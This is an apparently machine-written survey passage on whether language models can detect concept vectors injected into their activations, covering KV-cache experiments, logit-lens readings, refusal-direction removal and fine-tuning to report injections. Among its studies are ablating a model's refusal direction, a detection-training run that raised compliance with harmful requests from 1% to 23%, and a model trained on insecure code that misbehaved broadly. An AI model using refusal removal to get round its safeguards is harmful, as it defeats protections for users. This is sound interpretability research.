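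A gap doesn't necessarily come from self-monitoring, either. Singh and colleagues note, as Binder and colleagues did, that a model might predict its behaviour by simulating it. When asked what it would choose in some situation, it can work out the choice and report the result without examining any state it is already in. This gives it privileged access, because no other model can run exactly the same simulation. Simulation would also presumably favour capable models, which are better able to work out a choice and answer a question about it at the same time. Self-prediction could then improve with capability for a reason unrelated to whether a model notices an injected thought. The survey calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

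### What a rising curve can show

Suppose a family of models scores higher at 14B than at 3B, and that each size had its own post-training. Write S(size, training) for the score that a model of a given size would get after a given post-training. The observed rise then has two parts:

S(14B, own) − S(3B, own) = [S(14B, 3B's) − S(3B, own)] + [S(14B, own) − S(14B, 3B's)]

Here "own" means the model's actual post-training, and "3B's" means that of the 3B model. The first bracket is the effect of size with post-training held fixed, and the second is the effect of post-training with size held fixed. Both include the score of a 14B model with the 3B model's post-training, which none of these comparisons measured, so a curve through released models gives only the total of the two effects.

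If a developer used one recipe for every size, the second bracket would be zero, but the Qwen2.5 results suggest that this isn't a safe assumption. Refusals jumped from 0.2% at 14B to 43.9% at 32B, which suggests that the recipe changed or that it affected the larger model differently. Even with refusals excluded, the ordinary 32B model and the programming version scored 38.5 points apart. From 3B to 14B, the score rose by only 12.7 points. The programming version may differ in more than its post-training, so the 38.5 points are not a clean estimate of the second bracket, but they show how much scores can vary between models of the same size.

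The Llama curve has a similar defect. Its 1B and 3B models come from Llama 3.2 and its 8B model from Llama 3.1, so both model size and release change between 3B and 8B.

Successes on such a curve are more informative than failures. When a 3B model finds the altered sentence 65% of the time, against 20% by chance, that sensitivity evidently does not require a frontier model. When a 1B model fails, the cause may be its size or its training. Hahami and colleagues raised the same model's average localisation score from 9.6% to 60.6% with a short course of fine-tuning. The curve also does not extend to Claude. Lindsey never gave Opus 4.1 the localisation task, and Llama-3.1-8B could locate an injection but showed no measurable ability to report one.

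## Do small models that answer "no" hold a signal they do not report?

Godet's experiments showed that an injection can make "yes" more likely without changing a model's answer. In December 2025, Theia Vogel (vgel) looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, and published the results in a blog post, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. Vogel then extended the work with Martin Vaněk, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit in *Latent Introspection* (last revised November 2026).

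### Injecting first and asking later

In Lindsey's main experiment the injection continued during the reply. The Qwen experiment separates the two:

1. The first user message explains that a researcher can inject thoughts and will do so on half of the trials. A scripted reply follows, consisting only of a pair of braces. While the model processes these two messages, the researchers add a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers.
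2. They remove the vector.
3. A second user message asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. The researchers begin the answer with "The answer is" and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

A language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. When processing later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier positions and the values to take information from them. The software stores both in the KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again.

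The question's tokens pass through unaltered layers, and the text of the conversation is the same with or without an injection. Only the stored keys and values differ, so any change in the probability of "yes" must come from them and not from an injection still acting on the answer. The model also cannot infer the injection from its own earlier output, because it has not written any.

### From 0.3% to 39.9%

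With an accurate description of the injection and no further help, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. These are averages over nine concepts, with ten versions of each concept's vector. Someone who ran 50 trials in the usual way would most likely see 50 denials. The researchers read the probabilities directly because telling the two rates apart by counting answers would have taken tens of thousands of trials in each condition.

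They then added a document to the first message. It tells the model that it may have heard it cannot introspect, but that this is incorrect, then explains how stored keys and values make earlier states available to later tokens, and ends with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9%. The probability of a false "yes", without an injection, was 0.8%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than without the document. "No" was still the likelier answer on average, though in Vogel's original test "yes" reached 53% for the concept "cat".

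The result also depends on where and how strongly the experimenter injects. Vogel searched for a better range of layers and found that injecting at layers 18 to 33 raised the figure for "cat" to 89%. It also raised the figure for "bread", which was not used in the search, from 20% to 73%. Oddly, injecting "cat" at those layers no longer made the model talk about cats when it was asked what it was thinking about.

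The blogger bamdad, in *Same size, different mind*, ran a test closer to Lindsey's, in which the injection continued throughout a normally sampled reply. At first, none of the Qwen2.5 models named a concept in any of their 216 trials. The controls showed no problem, but the injections turned out to be roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's. At the corrected strength, the programming model named the right concept in five of 216 trials. The ordinary chat model of the same size never did, although it said "yes" in 47% of injected trials and in none without an injection. A small model's "no" can therefore simply mean that the injection was too weak.

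### Which concept was it?

A rise in "yes" answers could come from a general sense that something is unusual. To test whether the model also carries information about which concept was injected, Kulveit and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and asked for the right number. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say "love" would not alone produce the right digit.

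They scored the results by mutual information, which measures in bits how much the model's prediction reduces uncertainty about which concept they injected. If X is the injected concept and Y the predicted one, then:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [ p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Guessing gives 0 bits, and perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model scored 0.62 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. Across all 24 prompts the researchers tried, scores ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. They took these predictions from layer 62, shortly before the output, and left out the "no injection" option.

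With the document, the model gave the right digit an average probability of about 30% across the nine concepts, against 11% by chance, but the results varied widely between concepts. The probability was 99.7% for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", but only 0.4% for "cats" and 0.2% for "bread". The model also leaned towards "programming" and "truth" when the researchers had injected something else. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say they picked the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, so it might do worse on others.

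The model could not name concepts without the list, though Claude sometimes can. When Vogel started the model's answer with a claim of detection and left the concept blank, the probability of "cat" never rose much above 0.5% in any layer. The stored activations contain something specific to the concept, but the model can use it only when the prompt narrows the choice.

### Reading the answer before the final layer

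A model normally turns only its final state into scores for the next word, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that matrix to earlier layers too. If h is the state at some layer and W is the matrix, the provisional probabilities are:

p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here, norm rescales the state as the model does before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *PatchLens* (2026) describes this as finding what the model would predict if it had to make its prediction at that layer.

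In Qwen, "yes" began to rise only around layer 48, after the injection had ended at layer 42. The gap between injected and control trials was widest around layers 58 to 62, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Mutual information about the concept followed a similar pattern. Larger models can also have a hidden "yes". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald report that the middle layers of two far larger models favoured "yes" before the models denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the late layers.

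The logit lens cannot establish that the model contains the correct answer and that its last layers suppress it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method assumes intermediate states have the format the output layer expects, and that it shows correlation rather than causation. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the method is also biased towards some words over others until the very end of the network. Comparing injected with control trials removes a bias that affects both equally, but it does not show that the model uses the information at layer 60.

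Late drops also occur in tasks unrelated to introspection. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes models that suppress the correct answer in late layers when counting characters. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a 28-layer model not to use a certain word. When it obeyed, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. Late suppression can therefore either spoil a correct answer or make a model follow its instructions.

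Both may happen in Qwen. Vogel found that "yes" also rose in the late layers without an injection, though less, and that the last two layers pushed it down in every case. Those two layers therefore suppress "yes" whether it would be correct or mistaken. A learned habit of denial could cause this, but it would not obviously explain why information about the concept fades in the same layers, since picking a digit from a list does not involve denying anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes "gate" features in Gemma3-27B that promote "no". Similar features could plausibly suppress "yes" in Qwen, but Kulveit and colleagues did not test whether Qwen has them.

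### How well the controls hold

In this study too, the injection may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, even though it was off when the model answered. Kulveit and colleagues asked control questions in the same format after the same injections. When the prompt described the injection accurately, the probability of "yes" on questions with an obvious answer moved by less than 0.2 points. But a bias toward "yes" can barely change that probability when the model is already nearly certain of its answer, as Godet's calculation showed.

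Questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a harder test. Answers to these shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they shifted more than answers to the injection question. With the informative document, answers to the injection question shifted further, by 39.1 points. Some of the effect may therefore be a general shift in uncertain answers, though apparently not all of it.

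Another experiment shows how misleading the easy controls can be. In the original post, Vogel ran the first turn through a version of the model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code, which also made it misbehave more broadly. The ordinary model then answered the question. With the document in the prompt, "yes" rose from 0.8% to 6.0% while answers to the obvious questions hardly changed, and Vogel counted this as a detection. The later paper added ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Across its prompts, swapping models moved answers to those questions by 11.9 points on average and answers to the introspection questions by only 0.8. The researchers no longer interpret the result as detection.

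As a further check, the researchers replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size. Across 16 prompts, the noise raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the effect. Random vectors may still disturb a model less than meaningful ones of equal size, so this test does not entirely replace harder control questions.

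### Two larger models, two different responses

Kulveit and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%. All figures below come from prompts that describe the injection accurately.

| Model | No document | Informative document |
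|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |

Llama performed well without the document but badly with it, saying "yes" in 97% of control trials and only about 73% of injected ones. The larger Qwen model behaved more like the smaller one. It scored 55% without a document, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that it almost never reported an intervention. With any of the five documents it scored between 79% and 94%, even though one was filler text and another was about growing vegetables on a balcony.

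These differences do not follow model size. The two larger models have nearly the same number of parameters, but the one that does better without a document does far worse with the informative document. In all three models, the signal faded in the final layers and it was possible to recover some information about the concept, though less in the larger two (at most 0.92 bits for Llama and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5-72B).

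### What did the document change?

The document may have made the model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not it improved detection. We can check this using the figures for "cat" in Vogel's post. The last column gives the rise in d, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". This rise does not depend on how unlikely "yes" was to begin with.

| Prompt | "Yes", no injection | "Yes", "cat" injected | Rise in d |
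|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| With document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| With document, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| With filler text | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

The injection moved d slightly more with filler text than with the document, which was the same length. The document still looks far better in percentages, mainly because it started the model closer to "yes", where a similar shift in d changes the percentage much more. The shift was larger with either text than without, probably because of the added length. As Vogel notes, the injection covers the whole first message, so a longer message leaves more altered activations stored.

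The wrong-location prompt contained the same document but told the model that the injection was only between the brackets in the next message. The model started closer to "yes" than with any other prompt, yet the injection moved d less than half as far as it did with the correct location. A lower threshold for "yes" would not by itself reduce that movement, so the wording also changed how strongly the stored activations affected the answer. These results cover one concept, but they suggest that the jump to 39.9% overstates what the document's information contributed.

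A lower threshold cannot create a difference between injected and control trials, so even on this reading, something in Qwen's stored activations separates the two. The capability explanation is therefore wrong if it means that the model registers nothing, but it could still be right that the model does not recognise the change as an event in its own processing.

A text about balcony gardening helped Qwen2.5-72B about as much as the document explaining how earlier states reach later tokens. The gardening text doesn't cover stored keys and values, which suggests that the explanation didn't help by teaching the model the task. If it had, much of the capability explanation would still hold, because a model that needs instruction has less usable ability than one that does not, and a more capable model might work out where to look on its own. Qwen2.5-72B's best score, 96.6%, came from a prompt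 that combined a false claim that researchers had retrained its weights with a poetic essay on attention.

The 32B model did not need an accurate prompt either. It reached 84% with filler text when the researchers said only that they could make a concept more salient and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. With the accurate description and the informative document, it reached 70%. The 84% is weaker evidence of introspection than it appears, because a model in which "love" has become prominent can truthfully say that a concept seems salient without detecting that anyone put it there.

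The researchers favor the interpretation that the model has an ability that ordinary questions fail to bring out. The prompts changed none of its parameters, so whatever it used to answer "yes" was already there. Kulveit and colleagues also found that prompts which raised "yes" answers after an injection tended to yield more information about the concept (a correlation of 0.68). They take this as a hint that reporting an injection and identifying its concept draw on one ability. This evidence is weak because the correlation does not account for false positives and was absent in both larger models, and because the highest mutual information came from prompts with which the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance.

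The extent of this ability depends on what the stored activations do. Kulveit and colleagues now accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that an injected concept can persist without the model recognising it. They claim that the model's responses carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one, but not that the model monitors its own states. The hidden ability is well supported in that modest sense. A small model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information, and any remaining gap in capability is more likely to lie in getting the information into an answer.

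It also undermines comparisons with Claude. vgel and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.1's 20% success rate may be a lower bound, since Lindsey scored only what the model wrote. Claude's 20% and Qwen's near-zero rate both measure written answers to one kind of prompt, so the gap between them may be larger or smaller than the gap in what the two models register.

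## Does post-training suppress accurate self-reports or make them possible?

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, evidence of an injection builds up through the layers and then fades just before the model answers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three causes for the fading. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities, or to self-awareness in particular. Pre-training may have taught the model that AI assistants can't observe themselves, or that text rarely includes claims that they can. Or the question may be so unlike anything in training that the model defaults to a cautious "no". They tested none of these, but write that the most direct test of the first is to compare a base model with its post-trained version.

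In Gemma, Olmo and Claude, base models detect injections less well than assistants do, which is evidence against post-training only suppressing an existing ability. But weakening a finished assistant's tendency to refuse can make it detect far more injections. A reader of the summary by vgel and colleagues offered GPT-4 as a precedent for suppression, because post-training damaged its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

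### Removing the tendency to refuse

In many chat models, one direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether this learned refusal behaviour also leads models to deny having thoughts, and so to deny injections. Macar and colleagues estimated the refusal direction in Gemma3-27B, removed it from the activations while the model ran, and repeated the detection test.

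| Gemma3-27B at injection strength 2 | Ordinary assistant | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Injections detected and correctly named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positives on control trials | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The altered model's answers are more useful than the ordinary model's. If half of all trials contain an injection, the altered model's "yes" is right about 90% of the time. Its "no" lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to 28%, while the ordinary model's "no" lowers it only to 47%.

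The table overstates the gain, though, because it compares both models at injection strength 2. That strength was chosen because the altered model becomes incoherent at higher ones, but the ordinary model does much better at strength 4, where it detects about 38% of injections without false positives. Detections minus false positives come to 38 points for the ordinary model at strength 4 and 56.5 for the altered model at strength 2, a gain of about 18 points, compared with 46 when both are tested at strength 2.

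Removing refusal may have made Gemma more sensitive to injections or only readier to say "yes". A standard calculation from signal detection theory helps here. It assumes that the evidence on each trial varies along a bell curve, with a higher average when there is an injection, and it measures the distance between the two averages:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The altered model's sensitivity is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity that detected only 10.8% of injections would give a false positive on about one control trial in 850, close to the ordinary model's 0%. A lower threshold for reporting an injection could therefore explain the whole change. The calculation is rough because it pools 500 concepts that Gemma detects at very different rates. At strength 4, the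 ordinary model never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90% of the time.

We would expect this if the ordinary model had the information and a learned denial kept it from answering "yes". But the general drift towards "yes" could produce a similar result. If removing refusal weakened Gemma's initial "no", and an injection weakened it further, as it might on any question, detections would rise much more than false positives because control trials contain no injection. To rule this out, researchers would need to ask the altered model unrelated questions during injections. Removing refusal did not simply disable the gates that promote "no" in Gemma, since they still responded to injections in their usual way afterwards.

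Macar and colleagues repeated the test on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and Olmo 3.1 32B, estimating detection from the models' scores for "yes" and "no" rather than from written replies. Removing the refusal direction improved discrimination between injected and control trials in all four models, while removing a random direction generally did not. Across these models and Gemma, each model's largest gain ranged from 14.6 points for Olmo to 58.2 for Gemma. These figures probably overstate the effect, because each is the best of many combinations of layer and strength, with only ten control trials per combination. Average gains at strength 2 ranged from almost nothing for Olmo to 32.9 points for Gemma.

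Refusal training also affects what models say about other minds. Keeling (2026) found in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* that safety fine-tuning made models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and less likely to express spiritual belief. Removing the refusal direction reversed these changes, as did steering the models with a vector for consciousness. The models' ability to reason about other people's beliefs did not decline.

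This supports the idea that refusal and the denial of inner states are linked. It is also a reason for caution, because a model that has become more likely to say that a river has a mind may also become more likely to report having a thought, whether or not anyone injected one. Claims about minds in general can't be checked against an agreed answer, but the injection experiments have a check in the false positive rate, which for Gemma rose much less than the detection rate.

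### Training models to affirm inner states

Macar and colleagues also tried to remove the denial through training. They trained each of the same five assistants on about 1,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one set, the preferred answers affirmed having internal states such as emotions, and the rejected ones were standard denials such as "As an LLM, I don't have..." In another, the preferred answers made the weaker claim that the model does not feel things as humans do but has something that plays the same role.

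After training on the weaker claim, all five models discriminated better at strength 2. Training on outright affirmations improved all but Ministral-8B. The false positive rate stayed near zero in both cases. The gains were largest for Gemma and Qwen2.5-14B and smallest for Olmo.

Changing only the style of the answers did not work. When the preferred answers were full of surprise and delight, the models reported more injections but also gave many more false positives. Preferring tentative answers over firm ones made no difference. The content of the affirmations therefore mattered more than their tone, probably because the assistants had been applying a general rule, that an AI has no thoughts, to a factual question about one trial.

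The experiment shows only that learning to make these affirmations improved the models' answers to a different question, one with a known answer. It doesn't show that the affirmations are true, because GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, wrote the training answers, and the training would have rewarded a model for repeating them even if it had no inner states.

Only some denials are general disclaimers. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant often replied that an AI has no thoughts or feelings, which the blog *Research Notes* attributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training based on people's ratings of answers. Gemma, by contrast, replied that a trial with the concept "silk", which it never detected, felt like "a normal, empty starting point for a conversation". This reply described an inner state but still denied the injection, so Gemma may simply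 have missed the injection.

The scoring can't distinguish these cases. Macar and colleagues instruct the automated judge to count "I do not have thoughts" as a failure to detect, which is the correct answer on a control trial. A model that gives such a disclaimer on every trial will therefore have a false positive rate of zero.

### Convincing a model that it has no emotions

Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, tried the opposite by convincing models that they cannot feel emotion and then testing whether they report one. He used Qwen3-32B and the much larger Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each read a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel emotion and agreed with it.

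Kalfus also produced a version of Qwen that needed no argument in the prompt. He collected 1,200 answers that Qwen had written after reading the argument, and fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without it. As a control, he fine-tuned another copy the same way, using an argument that it cannot count letters. This matters because learning to disclaim any ability might make a model more negative about all its abilities.

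Each model then received an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, and a prewritten answer. While the model processed that answer, Kalfus injected an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing. He asked about emotion only afterwards, with the injection off, as in Kulveit and colleagues' experiments. He writes that the experiment perhaps shows internal effects of emotional introspection but is not evidence for or against consciousness.

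This design can show how a model's belief about itself affects its reports. If the argument makes a model less likely to report emotion but an injection still shifts its answer as much as before, the argument has only raised the response threshold. If the injection no longer shifts the answer, the argument has also stopped the signal from reaching the answer. As in those experiments, even a clear shift would not establish introspection, because the stored activations could cause the shift without the model recognising anything.

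Telling a model that it can introspect can also cause false positives. Kulveit and colleagues' document explaining that models can introspect made Llama 3.3 70B say "yes" on almost every control trial.

### Base models say "yes" too easily

Gemma's base model had no learned reluctance to report injections. It reported one on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4, so its "yes" answers carried essentially no information about whether an injection had occurred. Lowering its response threshold would not have made those answers more informative, since it already said "yes" often.

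A base model may do badly because it has not learned to treat the prompt as a conversation. Macar and colleagues gave the base model a plain-text dialogue with the turns labelled "User" and "Assistant". The finished Gemma assistant could still detect injections when the dialogue was in plain text, or when they removed the speaker labels. It did so less often than in its usual format, but without false positives. Plain text alone therefore doesn't explain the base model's failure.

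The base model may instead have continued the dialogue as fiction. If a scientist in a story asks a machine whether it detects an injected thought, the machine may well say yes because that makes a better story. Even the post-trained assistant began reporting injected thoughts when there were none after the researchers rewrote the dialogue as a story or named the speakers Alice and Bob. Post-training may therefore help partly by giving the model a stable role in which the question is about the model itself.

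That role doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gemma had a 0% false positive rate on prompts that numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but some higher numbers caused false positives. "Trial 30" reliably made the assistant claim to have detected a thought about apples.

### Which stage of training makes the difference?

Ai2, which develops Olmo, publishes copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Macar and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 32B after pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The model gave many false positives after both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Preference training reduced false positives to about zero, and Olmo's discrimination score rose from negative to positive.

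Olmo's preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The training process minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)])

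An answer's gain is the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, minus the logarithm of its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that affects how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

To find out which part of this procedure matters, Macar and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs.

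| Training added | Detection minus false positives (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different method that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers while staying close to the original model | −15.6 |
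| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

The methods that worked all contrasted a better answer with a worse one. Imitating good answers was evidently not enough, because it left the score about where it started. Staying close to the original model did not help either, and DPO worked without the frozen copy.

The shuffled and reversed versions show that it also matters which answer the training favours. The shuffled version used the same answers and formula but picked the preferred answer in each pair at random, and the model scored at chance. The reversed version trained the model to prefer the worse answers and produced the lowest score.

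The rise from −11.5 to 0.6 after shuffling isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model can reach zero by never saying "yes". Only a score above zero is evidence of discrimination. The judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, so an injection that garbled a reply could lower the detection rate of a model that otherwise said "yes" at random. The negative scores therefore probably don't mean that the models detected injections and reported the opposite.

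Counting only successes would also have been misleading. The model that imitated the preferred answers could not tell injected trials from control trials, yet it detected and named the right concept on 4.6% of injected trials, compared with 3.5% for the official Olmo model after DPO.

The subject of the training pairs mattered less than the contrast. Removing any one category, such as mathematics, code or safety, left the score between 8.3 and 14.2. Training on a single category gave scores from 3.8 for safety to 14.9 for multilingual text. The safety score had a margin of error of 2.7, so it is weak evidence of any effect. So discrimination in Olmo does not seem to come mainly from learning when to refuse, or from any data about the model's inner states.

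Macar and colleagues did not identify how preference training produces this effect. Rejected answers may contain more unsupported claims, which would teach the model to say "yes" only when it has some basis for doing so. This would explain why false positives fall, but not by itself why the model still reports some real injections, unless information about them was already present in its activations.

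DPO also doesn't work reliably. Olmo scored 14.4 with β at 0.1 but −0.3 with β at 0.5. When the researchers applied DPO to Olmo's base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning, it scored 8.4. Gemma's base model reached at most 4.6 with DPO, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished assistant, and scored −4.9 with the β that had worked best for Olmo. Macar and colleagues infer that Gemma's post-training included further stages or data that they could not reproduce. There is good evidence that preference training can produce some discrimination, but most of Gemma's ability remains unexplained.

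### What the Claude variants add

No Claude base model scored above zero in Lindsey's test either, but his measure is stricter than Macar and colleagues'. He subtracts the false positive rate from the rate at which a model correctly names the injected concept. A base model could report more injections on injected trials than on control trials and still score below zero if it usually gave the wrong name. His result shows that the base models could not do the whole task, but it is weaker evidence that they could not tell injected trials from control trials at all.

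Anthropic trained the helpful-only variants to avoid refusals and placed less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. In the three that did well (Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3), this training seems to have brought out an ability that ordinary post-training had hidden.

Lindsey reports no such success for the other variants, some of which had high false positive rates. The Opus 4 variant, for example, claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, most often about apples or elephants. The ordinary Opus 4 gave no false positives and was one of the two best models in the study. Its usual training therefore did not prevent it from reporting injections and may have helped it avoid false reports.

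The helpful-only procedure changes both refusal training and honesty training, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma separates the two better, but it similarly produced some new false positives along with more detections.

Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to "eliciting" strong introspective awareness, which implies that the ability exists in some form beforehand. Macar and colleagues write that it "emerges" from post-training. Results on a different task support a view closer to Lindsey's. The base version of Olmo 3 32B, a close relative of the model in the training experiments, could usually pick out the sentence that Rubin and colleagues had altered, so a base model can use information about an injection to answer some kinds of question. Post-training may add the ability to use that information to decide between "yes"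 and "no".

### Learned denial and missing discrimination

These findings don't conflict if different stages of post-training have different effects. Preference training can teach a model to say "yes" more often when there is an injection than when there isn't, and refusal training can then make it say "no" to most injections. Gemma seems to have gone through both. Its base model can't tell whether there is an injection, but its assistant can, and the assistant detects more injections when researchers remove the refusal direction.

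"Caused by training" therefore covers two different failures. In **learned denial**, lowering the model's threshold for saying "yes" would bring out correct reports. Gemma's assistant is the best-supported example. In **missing discrimination**, lowering the threshold would add false positives about as fast as detections. Examples are Gemma's base model and Olmo after supervised fine-tuning.

A single model can have both problems. Olmo discriminated only weakly even after preference training, and it gained the least both from removing refusal and from learning to affirm inner states, perhaps because it had less introspective ability to suppress. A model can also learn denial before post-training, by picking up the idea that machines have no thoughts from its pretraining text.

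If a model cannot yet tell whether there is anything to detect, a developer who stopped rewarding denials would mostly replace wrong denials with made-up detections, which users might find more convincing.

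## Can small models be trained to introspect, and what would that show?

Lindsey suggested that a "lightweight process" of training models to introspect might remove the differences between Claude models caused by "post-training quirks" and leave those that reflect real introspective ability. He also recommended measuring how far such training generalises. Several groups have since trained open-weight models to report injections. Models that had almost never done so learned to report most of them, which shows that they are large enough for the task. It is harder to establish whether they had the ability before training.

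### How much can a little training teach?

Suppose a model detects 5% of injections before brief training and 95% afterwards. If the training was too slight to build a new skill, it must have brought out one the model already had. This argument is stronger when the training changes fewer parameters and uses fewer examples, and when the skill generalizes further beyond those examples.

Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. The adapter adds the product BA to a large table of weights W, where B and A are much thinner tables. Their shared width, called the rank, limits how much the adapter can change W.

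The weak point is the assumption that slight training cannot build the skill. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, worked out the best possible detector for a known vector v, assuming that a model's activations vary between prompts along a bell curve. It computes this score and reports an injection if the score is high enough:

score = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the model's actual activations, μ is the activations expected for that prompt, and Σ describes how activations normally vary. The detector subtracts μ from h, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and measures how far the remainder points along v. Apart from estimating μ, the detector only computes a weighted sum, which a network can easily learn to do.

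Slight training could therefore teach a model to recognise concept vectors without any wider ability to observe its own states. Testing the model on new concepts doesn't rule this out, because researchers make all the vectors in a study by the same method, so the vectors may share features unrelated to their meaning. Better tests would use different questions, naturally occurring states, and vectors made by other methods.

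### Seven models that learned to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used rank-32 adapters to train seven assistants on 500 concepts. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector for the model to name. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained random noise or no injection. The researchers injected only at the last token of the prompt and tested the models on 121 other concepts.

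| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. Size did not determine the results, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as a Llama model ten times larger. Even the lowest score is not a firm limit, because Llama 3 8B reached 88% at about the same layer in a separate test of injection depth.

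To find out what the models had learned, the researchers made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and scaled them all to the same size. Detection rates ranged from 64% to 96% for methods whose vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), and from 1% to 9% for methods with a similarity below 0.3. The rate was zero for random directions. The researchers conclude that training produced "a geometric detector rather than a generic anomaly detector".

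We would expect this if the models had learned a new detector for one family of vectors. It is not conclusive, because a vector that points elsewhere may no longer represent the concept, in which case the model had no thought about it to detect. The models were also trained to reject random noise, which would have discouraged them from learning a more general detector.

Training seems to have created only part of the mechanism. In the trained Gemma 2 9B, vectors for different concepts gradually turn towards one shared direction as they pass through the layers, and the model reports a detection when they reach it. The untrained model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way, which a simple formula predicts almost as well as in the trained model, but the resulting direction does not trigger a report in the trained model. The researchers infer that training redirected an existing process.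 However, that process only carries a disturbance through the network, and the link from the disturbance to the words "I detect" appears to be new.

Although described as lightweight, the training also changed the models' other behavior. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the adapter's effect restored the score to 78.1% but reduced detection to 43%. In Qwen2.5 32B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% even without an injection.

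Some of the gain may come from the weaker refusals, which could release reports that the model had suppressed. Removing the refusal direction from another Gemma model had greatly increased its detection rate. However, Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that even light fine-tuning on other subjects can weaken refusals. Fine-tuning a model for the same time on ordinary instructions alone would show how much detection improves without detection training.

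### Teaching Llama to find the altered sentence

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, which also compared models by size, Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. The researchers began each answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought, so the models learned to supply the sentence number but not to decide whether there was an injection. The 1-billion-parameter model reached its best score after about 2,000 examples.

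The table gives accuracy on 50 new concepts, averaged over all layers and strengths. Chance is 10%.

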